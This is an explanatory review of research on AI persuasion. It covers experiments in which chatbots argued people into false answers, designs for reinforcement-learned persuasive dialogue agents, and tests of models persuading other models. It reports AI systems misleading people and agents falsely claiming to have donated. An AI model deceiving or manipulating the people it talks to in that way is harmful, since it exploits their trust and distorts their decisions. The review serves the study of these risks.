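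The figure depends heavily on the coding rules. Three-quarters of the "peripheral" comments were expressions of emotion, and many of these were angry demands to punish whoever had made the rumour. The people who wrote them had evidently realised that it was false. They may have worked that out by studying the shadows in the video or read it in the comment above, but an angry comment doesn't reveal which. The coders also classed waiting for an official announcement as peripheral, though it is a sensible response to a video that one can't verify.

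Hou acknowledges that commenters may be more emotional than people who only watch, and that a comment doesn't directly reveal the thinking behind it. The study also didn't measure whether anyone believed the rumours, or compare them with rumours made without AI. The 90.5% is best read as a description of how people comment, and it can't show that realistic AI content was the cause.

### Warmth, personal references and an agreeable companion

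A more direct approach is to keep the arguments the same and change only their presentation. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, did this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read that a fictional city was planning a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment from 0 to 100. They then questioned a GPT-5.4 assistant, which always used the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, the participants gave both answers again.

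Some participants had a warm assistant, which praised their questions and added emojis. Others had one that related its points to their jobs or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. The remaining groups got both features or neither.

The plain assistant did best. Adding only warmth or only personal references made it less persuasive by about 7 points on the confidence scale. The assistant with both features came within 4 points of the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Praise and tailoring may have looked like sales tactics, or the analogies may have diluted the arguments. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the features from those of readability and length, because both features made the answers easier to read and personal references also added about 21 words.

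The features had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. So most people who had agreed with the experts sided instead with an assistant that had no special credentials. They may have found its arguments good, trusted it because it was an AI, or followed whoever spoke last. A version with weak arguments would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The city was imaginary, so participants had little reason to think hard about its budget.

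The presence of others can also act as a cue. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI persuader urge 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the chat as another target of the persuasion. Yuu was sceptical at first, but was persuaded on the third turn in two groups and stayed unconvinced to the end in the other. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

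In the two groups that had the friendly chat, attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when the companion, Yuu, was persuaded than when it held out. The right baseline for a companion's value is the group that talked to the persuader alone. Neither group with a persuaded Yuu differed reliably from that group, but attitudes moved 0.36 points less in the group where Yuu held out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a sceptical companion hurts persuasion than that an agreeable one helps.

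Sasaki and Inaba interpret the results as conformity. Participants' acceptance, which they rated afterwards while rereading the conversation, did jump on the turn when Yuu gave in. But the sceptical Yuu also raised questions and counter-arguments, and participants may have resisted because they found these persuasive, which would be central-route persuasion. An agent that simply said "I'm not convinced" would be a cleaner test of conformity.

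### When the AI argues for the wrong answer

If people weigh an AI's arguments, it should generally be harder for the AI to persuade them of false claims than of true ones, at least on subjects they know something about. Liu and colleagues ran a quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human was told to argue for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders shifted accuracy by about 8 points in either direction. Claude could therefore mislead people at least as easily as help them.

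Claude's more frequent use of words such as "completely" and "totally" seems to have contributed to its advantage. People complied more with persuaders who used these words often. Of the five features that the researchers analysed together, including length and positive tone, only this one reliably accounted for part of Claude's advantage. But word counts ignore context, and a second model, DeepSeek v3, used such words even more than Claude and was less persuasive.

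Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Compliance with wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with correct answers did not reliably fall. The drop was larger after a person had recognized a bad argument. Among people who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, later compliance fell from 73% to 61%. The same experience with a human persuader did not change later compliance.

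*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this learning more directly. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had first answered. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each discussion.

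The persuasion rate in the table is the share of trials in which the participant adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two rows, participants were unsure about that question. In the other rows, they had been confident and correct, so the adviser always gave a wrong answer. In the "hint" rows, the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
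|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Confident and correct, hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Confident and correct, hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

Participants who saw the correct answers learned to discount a bad adviser, though not completely. Those who did not see the answers followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times about as readily as one that had always been right. The difference between 48% and 38% could be chance. This does not necessarily contradict the wariness that Liu and colleagues found, because a fall of 1.6 points per question would come to only about 6 points over four discussions, too little to detect with groups of around 50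 people.

Comparing hints with conversations helps separate the effect of the source from the effect of what it says. Participants had the same AI with the same track record in both formats, but conversations persuaded 42% of them overall and hints persuaded 17%. Trust in the source can explain the 17%. The remaining 25 percentage points must come from something in the conversation, which could be the arguments, the fluency or the friendliness.

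There is some evidence that the arguments mattered. On the first four questions, among participants who never saw the correct answers, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, being right gave it no advantage. True answers seem to have been easier to defend in a discussion, and participants seem to have noticed. However, the advisers who were right on these questions were always right, so participants' growing trust in them could have contributed.

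Jones and colleagues then pooled the questions on which truth and track record were independent. They estimated that the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. The difference arose mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answers. This fits the theory's claim that weighing arguments takes ability, which includes prior knowledge, since people who know little about a question have little to check the AI's reasoning against.

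The AI's own behaviour may account for some of the truth advantage. It gave up its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer, and almost never when it defended a true one. Excluding the conversations where it gave up made the overall advantage slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the link with confidence remained.

Participants who scored higher on need for cognition were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation. The analysis adjusted for whether the answer was true but did not test whether this effect differed between true and false answers, so some of these participants may have resisted true answers as much as false ones.

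Flattery was also associated with success, especially when the AI used it in its opening message. In the flood-barrier experiment, by contrast, an assistant that praised people's questions was less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues assigned that praise at random, while Jones and colleagues observed flattery in conversations where the AI chose its own words and may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. The flood-barrier experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of praise, at least when it comes with emojis.

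In a final experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people on 83% of questions, while human advisers persuaded them on 65%. On the last question, the AI was far more persuasive if it had always been right than if it had been right half the time (90% against 55%). For human advisers, the gap was small (51% against 45%) and could have been chance. Participants learned the correct answers, so it was reasonable to rely more on an AI that had always been right. A track record is a source cue that people can use without weighing the arguments, but it is also evidence about whether the next answer will be correct. People's trust in the AI before it had a track record is more worrying. On the first question, it won 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for the human advisers.

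### How long the effects last

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer, so researchers might hope to infer the route from how long an effect lasts. In the Levers study's first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 contests with human persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

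These figures are hard to interpret because the theory doesn't predict how fast either sort of opinion should fade. In Chaiken's experiment, even the students with little reason to think kept most of their opinion change for ten days, and nobody knows how much would have been left after a month. If an AI's effect has faded by half, what remains could come from careful thought, from a cue whose influence fades slowly, or from averaging over people who responded in different ways.

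The best-known case of lasting change is the 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and GPT-4 argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. The central route is a plausible explanation, since the model could answer each person's own reasons. But Yazan and colleagues point out that every persuasive conversation was personalized, so the experiment can't show how much the personalization contributed.

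Later work makes it less clear that good evidence did the persuading. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which language models reduced conspiracy beliefs just by getting people to reflect on how uncertain those beliefs were. This is still elaboration, but it doesn't depend on new facts. In 2026 Costello and a larger team reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Talking to a model therefore doesn't reliably move people toward the side with better evidence.

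Researchers could learn more from how long opinion changes last if they followed up the crossed experiment on the driving charge. They could compare local drivers who changed their minds after hearing relevant claims with uninvolved people who changed theirs after hearing many irrelevant ones. If both groups moved equally far at first but the drivers' new opinions lasted longer, that would be good evidence that the drivers had weighed the arguments. Follow-ups so far have mostly measured how much of an average effect remains, without identifying which participants had thought about what they heard.

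## How is a persuasive dialogue agent built?

Most of the AI persuaders in the experiments above were general-purpose chatbots with a few lines of instructions. Other research builds persuaders from separate components, with one to interpret what the persuadee has just said, one to pick a persuasion strategy from a list, and one to put that strategy into words. This takes more work than writing a prompt, and it is worthwhile only if the choice of strategy affects what people do.

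### The Persuasion for Good conversations

Much of this research relies on one set of conversations. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. In each of 1,017 conversations, one randomly chosen worker tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Persuaders got tips on strategy with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be discussing a charity. Afterwards, each person privately entered how much they wanted to give. Fifty-four percent of the persuadees gave something.

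Four research assistants then labelled every sentence in 300 of the conversations. Their scheme has ten strategies.

| Strategy | What the persuader does |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons or evidence that a donation will do good |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a moving story, or tries to evoke empathy, anger or guilt |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and record |
| Foot in the door | Asks for a small donation before a larger one |
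| Self-modelling | Announces an intention to donate too |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate and how much |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks what the persuadee thinks of the charity |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own life or past donations |

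The persuadee's route can't be identified from these labels, just as it can't from the techniques that Poungpeth and colleagues counted. One example of a logical appeal is a bare assertion that the donation could help many young children, while one credibility appeal is a link to the charity's financial reports, which a careful donor might study for some time.

Agreeing to donate turned out to be a poor guide to donating. In the labelled conversations, 236 persuadees agreed to give, but 88 of them then gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper prints these as 43% and 11%, which would imply a total closer to 200.)

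### One turn, step by step

In one of the published conversations, the persuader describes Syrian children growing up with the daily threat of violence. The persuadee answers that growing up in a war zone must be terrible. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built an agent that would handle this reply in five steps:

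1. Classify the persuadee's move. A small language model sorts the reply into one of 23 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. It might file this one as a positive reaction. If the persuadee had asked a factual question, the agent would skip the choice of strategy and answer from a template or a database.
2. Represent the conversation. One model turns the dialogue so far into a list of 384 numbers that capture its meaning. Another guesses the persuadee's personality from the latest exchange and adds 81 more.
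3. Choose a strategy. A neural network estimates how much each of 27 moves would help and takes the best. The human persuader in the transcript made a credibility appeal at this point, mentioning that donors can sponsor a particular child. Suppose that the agent also picks a credibility appeal.
4. Write the reply. The agent looks up sentences that human persuaders used for that strategy in the original conversations, and picks one that fits. If nothing is close enough, a language model writes a reply instead.
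5. Score the outcome. Three small models read the dialogue and estimate whether the persuadee will agree, how much they will give, and whether they will change their mind.

An error early in this chain affects every later step. The classifiers that recognise the persuader's and persuadee's moves are correct about 68% of the time on average.

To pick a sentence in step 4, the agent gives each candidate i a score:

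score(i) = 0.8 × sim(i, c) − 0.2 × max sim(i, j)

Here sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, c is the conversation so far, and j ranges over the candidates already selected. The score rises with relevance and falls with repetition. For example, a sentence with a relevance of 0.70 that nearly duplicates an earlier candidate (similarity 0.90) scores 0.38. A slightly less relevant sentence (0.65) that says something new (similarity 0.20) scores 0.48, so it ranks higher.

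Reusing human sentences keeps the replies natural, but it can make the agent say things that are untrue of software. In the original conversations, one persuader says they give a little to charity each month, and another says they have replaced birthday presents with donations.

### How the strategy chooser learns

The network in step 3 learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. Researchers must specify what the agent observes (the state), what it can do (the actions) and what it should aim for (the reward).

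In Zeng and colleagues' system, the state is the list of 465 numbers from step 2. The 81 that describe personality come from surveys that the original participants filled in before their conversations, on traits such as agreeableness, moral concerns and decision-making style. The agent can't give its persuadee a survey, so it predicts these numbers from what they write and updates the prediction every turn. The actions are the 27 moves. The reward after each turn is:

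r = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The paper's equation repeats the change-of-mind term where the agreement term should be, but the text makes the intention clear. The last term discourages the agent from extracting promises that people don't keep.

An agent that only chased the next reward would never ask a friendly question, since a question rarely produces a donation on the spot. The network therefore learns Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as well as it can. After each turn, it compares its old estimate with a new target:

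y = r + 0.99 × Q′(s′, a*)

Here s′ is the state after the persuadee's next reply, and a* is the move that the network currently rates highest in that state. Q′ is an older copy of the network, and the factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

To illustrate with invented numbers, the network might initially value the credibility appeal at 0.70. The persuadee responds favorably to the idea of sponsoring a child, and the three scoring models estimate agreement at 0.5, donation at 0.3 and change of mind at 0.1. The reward is 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.30. If the older copy of the network values the best next move at 0.60, the target is 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.89. Training then nudges the estimate from 0.70 toward 0.89 by reducing the squared difference between them.

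The older copy is needed because a network that both picks the best move and estimates its value tends to pick moves it has overrated. The network also splits each estimate into the value of the situation and the advantage of a particular move over the average move. When a persuadee has already offered two dollars, the situation is promising whatever the agent does next, and the split keeps that high value from being attributed to the agent's latest sentence.

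Reinforcement learning needs far more practice conversations than real donors would tolerate, so the language model Mistral played the persuadee in 1,000 training conversations. Zeng and colleagues then collected 240 test conversations for each version of the agent. Versions that used the personality estimates generally earned more reward, and including the change-of-mind term was associated with fewer or smaller changes of mind.

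However, these rewards are only predictions, and the models that make them are weak. R², the share of variation in real outcomes that a model accounts for, was 0.155 for donations, 0.063 for changes of mind and 0.015 for agreement, which is not reliably above zero. The agreement prediction is therefore close to noise, yet it carries 40% of the weight in the reward formula. The same predictors also graded the final agent, and no human ever talked to it. The results show that the agent learned to score well with these predictors, which may have little to do with persuading people.

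### Shortlists, transcripts and teams of agents

Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025), in *DialogXpert*, also train a network to estimate the value of strategies, but they use a language model to narrow the options first. At each turn of a donation conversation, the language model uses the dialogue and a running record of the persuadee's apparent emotions to select the four most suitable of 19 possible moves. The value network picks one of the four, and the language model writes the reply. A language model also acts as the critic and assesses whether the persuadee has refused, is neutral, is positive but undecided, or has decided to donate. The software converts these assessments into rewards.

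With the shortlist, the network doesn't have to learn by trial and error not to thank someone who has just refused. The value network also seems to help. Without it, success fell from 97% to 88% in a haggling task and from 99% to 94% in emotional-support conversations, although the paper has no such comparison for donations. With a 14-billion-parameter language model, the full system succeeded in 91% of donation conversations. All of these conversations were between language models.

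One of the 19 moves tells the model to say something like "I also donated". A human persuader can say this honestly, but an agent with no money can't, and in Smith and colleagues' terms it would be deceiving the persuadee.

*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts strategies from transcripts instead of using reward training. A language model first labels the persuader's move at each turn of the 1,017 donation conversations. It also uses the persuadee's response to write a short rule about what to do or avoid in that situation. In the haggling task, for example, one rule is to offer a concession, such as immediate pickup, when the seller signals that the price is firm.

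The software then groups similar moments from different conversations into 150 typical situations. For each situation, it builds a tree whose branches are the sequences of moves that persuaders made next. It scores each branch mainly by how those conversations ended, with an adjustment for small samples. A branch that worked both times it was tried gets an adjusted success rate of 34%, while one that worked 80 times out of 100 gets 71%. During a live conversation, the agent finds the situation most like the current one and retrieves the relevant rules and the best branch. A language model adapts them into advice for the next reply and the longer plan.

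Yang and colleagues call the transcripts expert knowledge, but they acknowledge that the persuaders were probably ordinary users, not professionals. In a separate test on haggling, the agent built from transcripts written by GPT-5 had a 50% success rate, compared with 44% for the agent built from the best human transcripts.

*MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these designs, a team of agents. Before the conversation, one agent picks one of Cialdini's seven principles of influence as the overall approach. At each turn, a second agent infers what the persuadee believes and wants, a third turns the principle into five concrete strategies, and a fourth writes the reply. After practice conversations, an evaluator records whether the principle worked, so the team can use the result next time. The researchers tested the team on 525 scenarios from 35 domains,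 such as health, finance and family.

With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the team succeeded in 79% of scenarios, compared with 45% for the same model working alone. But the rule for choosing a principle is crude. It counts past successes in the domain and ignores failures, so a principle that worked 30 times out of 60 ranks above one that worked 10 times out of 10. Principles that the team tries early can keep the highest counts just because the team keeps using them.

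### Does the choice of strategy matter?

All of these systems are built on the assumption that the right strategy at the right moment makes a donation more likely. Wang and colleagues checked this in 252 of their labelled conversations and found that only one of the ten strategies, donation information, was reliably associated with giving. But they pointed out that people who already intended to donate may simply have asked how to do it.

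A larger reanalysis found little more. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, had three open language models label all 10,600 persuader turns in the 1,017 conversations. The labels covered 41 strategies in 11 categories, based partly on Cialdini's principles. No category was reliably associated with donating after correction for the number of tests. A statistical model based on which categories appeared in each conversation had a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, so it predicted donations hardly better than a model without that information. It ranked a conversation that led to a donation above one that didn't 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

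Some individual strategies did stand out:

| Strategy | Conversations that used it | Donated when used | Donated when not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt induction | 104 | 32.7% | 56.0% |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 72.2% | 52.2% |
| Commitment and consistency | not reported | 63.5% | 51.2% |

The guilt result is the most robust. A typical guilt line describes children dying of hunger and asks whether the persuadee doesn't want to help stop it. The gap was about 23 percentage points with each of the three labelling models, even though their labels often differed and all three flagged only 16 of the same conversations. Petrova and colleagues suggest that people resist when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose.

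Another explanation is that persuaders turn to guilt when they are already losing. The timing of guilt fits this explanation. When the first guilt-inducing line came early in the conversation, 46% of persuadees donated, compared with only 16% when it came late. Only late guilt differed reliably from no guilt. Guilt still predicted fewer donations after the researchers adjusted for how positive and interested the persuadee sounded, but these are imperfect measures of reluctance. Both explanations are probably partly true. An early appeal to guilt may do some harm, but these data can't show how much.

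Reciprocity has the opposite problem because, in this study, it includes offers to match the persuadee's donation, and a persuader is more likely to make that offer to someone who already sounds willing. The association was also weaker and was statistically significant with only two of the three labelling models.

The reported donation amounts are less trustworthy than the share of people who gave anything. Petrova and colleagues report an average donation of $2.17 across all conversations, while Wang and colleagues reported $0.35. Participants could not give more than their pay, which Zeng and colleagues put at $2, so the released data probably contain some impossible entries. The finding that guilt cut the average gift from $2.34 to $0.67 therefore needs checking.

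Strategy may still matter. The average conversation contained more than four strategies, and the most common category appeared in 72% of conversations, so recording only whether a strategy appeared is a crude measure. The labels also ignore argument quality. The strong and weak messages in the 1981 exam experiment would both have counted as rational appeals. A category that mixes good reasons with bad ones will predict little even if people weigh reasons carefully.

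Random assignment is a better test because it prevents persuaders from reserving guilt appeals for the hard cases. The Levers study assigned strategies at random and found differences between them, so the instruction a persuader follows can matter. But the reanalysis casts doubt on whether a label such as "credibility appeal" captures what makes one reply work better than another.

METRO's results also suggest that a persuasive agent doesn't need to know moves specific to asking for donations. In donation conversations with simulated persuadees, strategies extracted from people haggling over second-hand goods worked almost as well as strategies extracted from donation conversations (75.5% against 78%).

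### Does it help to model the listener's mind?

Theory of mind means working out what other people believe and want. It seems obviously useful to a persuader, since the best reply depends on whether someone can't afford a donation or distrusts charities.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding their agents one at a time. GPT-4o mini alone succeeded in 45% of scenarios. Adding the agent that infers beliefs and desires raised this to 57%, and adding the one that turns those inferences into concrete strategies raised it to 66%. The rest of the gain came from choosing an overall principle based on past successes.

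However, the test favours this design. The persuadee was another copy of GPT-4o mini, given a scripted belief and desire and told to accept the advice once both were satisfied. In one scenario, a friend tries to persuade Emily to leave an unhappy relationship. In the script, she fears she won't find anyone else, and the team's guess was almost identical. An agent that identifies the scripted worry has found the condition for winning. Real people rarely have such a condition, and they may stay in a relationship for reasons they haven't put into words.

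The researchers also asked one undergraduate to hold ten conversations without knowing which system was replying. In the published example, the system is promoting a public-speaking course, and the student objects that classes are a nuisance and that their salary hasn't arrived. The team suggested recorded lessons and enrolling after payday. The model on its own took several turns to offer flexible scheduling and payment by instalments. The team's reply is better, but the student had stated both obstacles outright, so answering them took attentiveness more than theory of mind.

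Evidence on personality is no stronger. Wang and colleagues found that emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extraverts, though not among people in general. But they tested many combinations of strategies and traits on a small sample, and they warn against reading too much into the results. Zeng and colleagues' personality estimates improved only the predicted rewards. In the Levers study, personal information about real participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The models had this information from the start, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from learning about someone during the conversation. Still, it suggests that any benefit with real people will be much smaller than the gains with scripted ones.

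### Simulated listeners and lenient judges

Simulated persuadees are cheap, and researchers can use them thousands of times without recruiting people. They also tend to be easily persuaded. In the donation task, the instructions for DialogXpert's persuadee say only that someone is trying to get a donation to Save the Children, and that the reply should be one short sentence. They give the persuadee no budget, bills or other reason to refuse. Rakib and colleagues also used the same language model as persuader, persuadee and critic, so an argument that the model tends to favor has an advantage at every stage.

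Simulated persuadees can also take on the persuader's role by mistake. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the agent asks how much the persuadee would like to give, and the persuadee responds by asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and explaining how many children it would feed.

To make their simulated persuadees more varied, Yang and colleagues gave 200 of them different personalities and decision-making styles. METRO persuaded every extravert but only 45% of the neurotic personas, so a researcher could change the overall score considerably by changing how many of each there were.

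They also tested their system and its rivals on five volunteers from their research group and academic circle, who held about 60 donation conversations with each system. All the systems in the table ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026 standards.

| System | Success with simulated persuadees | Success with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Prompt with feedback from a second model | 61.5% | 58.3% |
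| Search through possible continuations | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Trained strategy chooser | 73.0% | 63.3% |
| Rules extracted from simulated conversations | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| METRO | 78.0% | 66.1% |

Every system did worse with people than with simulated persuadees, but the size of the drop varied. The first two were equally good in simulation, yet one was far more successful than the other with volunteers. If this holds up, simulations exaggerate success and can also give the wrong ranking of systems. However, five colleagues are a very small sample, and METRO's lead over the trained strategy chooser comes to about two conversations. The large gap between the plain prompt and the other systems is the strongest evidence that some form of planning helped, at least with this model.

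The definition of success varies too. Zhang and colleagues' judge, again GPT-4o mini, counts a conversation as a success if the persuadee shows clear interest or wants to learn more. It can also declare success if it takes the persuadee's place and judges that it would be persuaded. Emily's conversation ended as a success when she said that maybe she needed to think about what she wanted and deserved, although she had not agreed to leave her boyfriend.

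METRO's judge is stricter. It gives 1 point for a decision to donate but only 0.1 for a positive attitude, and it requires an average above 0.6 over five readings of the conversation. This makes its 78% more meaningful than MA2P's 79%, though the tasks also differ. Neither figure is comparable with DialogXpert's 91%. Even within DialogXpert's own results, some rival systems average more turns per conversation than the eight-turn limit that Rakib and colleagues describe, so they were probably tested under different rules.

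Even a strict judge of transcripts can detect only a promise to donate, not an actual donation. When Wang and colleagues' participants had real money to give, more than a third of those who agreed to donate gave nothing. A simulated persuadee has no later chance to back out, so a system that is good at extracting polite agreement would score very well in these tests.

Measuring donations avoids most of these problems. In the 2026 contest with professional canvassers, a general-purpose model with short instructions raised more real money than the professionals, without a separate strategy planner or a personality estimate. None of the four systems described here has been tested that way. The most useful comparison would have the same recent model ask two groups of donors for money, using a strategy planner with only one group, and measure how much each group gives. Until someone runs that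 comparison, there is little reason to think a planner would help a current model raise more money.

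## Are language models persuaded by arguments or by surface cues?

The simulated donors in these experiments stood in for people, but a language model can also be the real target of persuasion, like the assistant that manages the charity visitor's giving budget. The two-route theory doesn't apply directly to such a model, because the theory relies on motivation and a model has nothing at stake in an exam policy or a flood barrier.

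Researchers can still test what changes a model's answer by varying the quality of the arguments separately from cues such as length or order, as in the 1981 exam experiment. The closest equivalent to how much a person elaborates is how much reasoning the model writes. In some models, users can switch this reasoning on and off.

The analogy is loose because a cue saves a hurried person effort, while a model processes every word of a message whether or not the words affect its answer. The model's written reasoning may discuss the persuader's bad argument at length, and it is not a full record of how the model reached its answer. Motivation is the hardest part to reproduce. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments, originally run on people, with ten models. One experiment varied whether a policy would affect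 participants personally and what the political parties thought of it. Across its 20 conditions, the models' average support had little relation to people's (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, was never above 0.22). So researchers can't assume that telling a model an issue is important will have the effect it had on students in 1981.

### Swapping out the persuader's reasoning

In the most detailed work on surface cues, models try to persuade one another. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, three of which could run with or without written reasoning. For factual topics, it used nearly 10,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and kept only those that the persuadee first answered correctly. The persuader was told to assume that a particular wrong answer was true and explain why it made sense. The persuadee then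 saw the question again with this message and had to reply with a single letter.

As before, the persuasion rate is the share of trials in which the persuadee adopts the persuader's answer. The remain rate is the share in which it keeps its original answer, and the other rate is the share in which it gives a third answer or no valid answer.

Since the persuadee always starts out right and the persuader is always wrong, a high persuasion rate here is a failure.

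Letting the persuadee read the persuader's written reasoning, as well as its final message, raised the persuasion rate by about 21 percentage points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other material. They did this with one pair of small models, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B as persuader and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as persuadee. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Padding tokens are blanks with no meaning.)

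| What came with the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless filler produced about four-fifths of the gain that real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion produced a larger gain than reasoning. But content still matters. The last row shows that another model's reasoning left the persuader worse off than no reasoning at all, whereas any long text should have helped if the persuadee had responded only to length.

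This doesn't mean the persuadee rewards good reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning, but the replacement text came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. A strong model defending a wrong answer may work out the right one and so remind the persuadee of it. They also matched the length of the filler and the repeated conclusion to that of the original reasoning, but apparently didn't do so for Gemini's text.

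Further tests help separate the effects of length and repetition. With 20 tokens of padding, the persuasion rate was 47.0%, about the same as with no added text, and with 1,000 tokens it was 67.8%. Twenty tokens of the conclusion, roughly one sentence, gave 62.3%, the same rate as padding the length of the original reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens. When the total length was fixed at 362 tokens, one statement of the conclusion surrounded by padding gave about 73%, and ten statements gave about the same. So an extra statement of the conclusion helps the persuader a lot, but nine more add almost nothing.

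Zhao and colleagues call this a length bias, meaning that models find longer messages more convincing. Filler may instead disrupt a small model, for instance by separating the question from the point where the model has to answer. A long message can sway people because it suggests that the persuader has a lot to say. Random symbols wouldn't give that impression, so the effect may not be peripheral-route persuasion.

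The persuadee also had little chance to elaborate, because Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model and its single-letter reply left no room to work through an argument. The theory predicts that cues matter most in this situation. A more informative test would repeat the swaps with a reasoning model as the persuadee and check whether the filler loses its effect.

### Reasoning as a defence

Written reasoning made persuadees harder to mislead about facts. Switching it on lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points on average when the persuader's own reasoning was hidden, and by 10.4 points when it was visible. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less. This fits the idea that elaboration protects against bad arguments. But these persuadees had all started with the right answer, so a model that reasons may just be solving the question again and ignoring the persuader.

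Zhao and colleagues also tested models on matters of opinion, using 1,000 debatable claims. Models were easier to persuade on these, and the benefit of reasoning is less clear. In one test, persuadees rated their support for a claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how much of the distance to full support they covered. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan covered 53% of the distance with reasoning and 87% without. The researchers present this comparison as confirmation that reasoning helps models resist persuasion, but with the other three persuaders the gap was four, three and zero percentage points.

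Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In one published example, the question is which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics. The persuader argues for "humans", on the grounds that a virus must adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. The persuadee's written reasoning goes through the argument in some detail and accepts it, even though the argument answers a different question.

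Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that changes only the persuadee's instructions. The new instructions tell it to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its reasoning, and then decide from the facts and its own knowledge. The persuasion rate fell and the remain rate rose for several persuadees. But the new instructions also let the persuadee write out its reasoning, which the original ones had forbidden, and this may have helped more than being told to look for flawed statements.

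Another problem is that the persuader was always wrong, so a model that ignored every message would have scored perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the defence can suppress useful changes of mind, a problem some training methods try to solve.

### Attention and chains of agents

Zhao and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In the final layer, each token of the persuader's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention on average, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. Confident phrases such as "makes perfect sense" also received a lot of attention. When the researchers masked the conclusion and left the explanation in place, the persuadee no longer adopted the wrong answer.

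This evidence is weaker than it looks. An explanation with twenty times as many tokens as the conclusion would receive about the same total attention. Masking the conclusion can also hide which answer the persuader recommends, and a persuadee is unlikely to adopt an answer it hasn't seen. The researchers treat the analysis as diagnostic because attention does not establish what caused the answer.

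Because a message in a multi-agent system may pass through several agents, the researchers had one agent persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. On factual questions, the influence often faded. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% when the much smaller Llama-3-8B relayed its argument.

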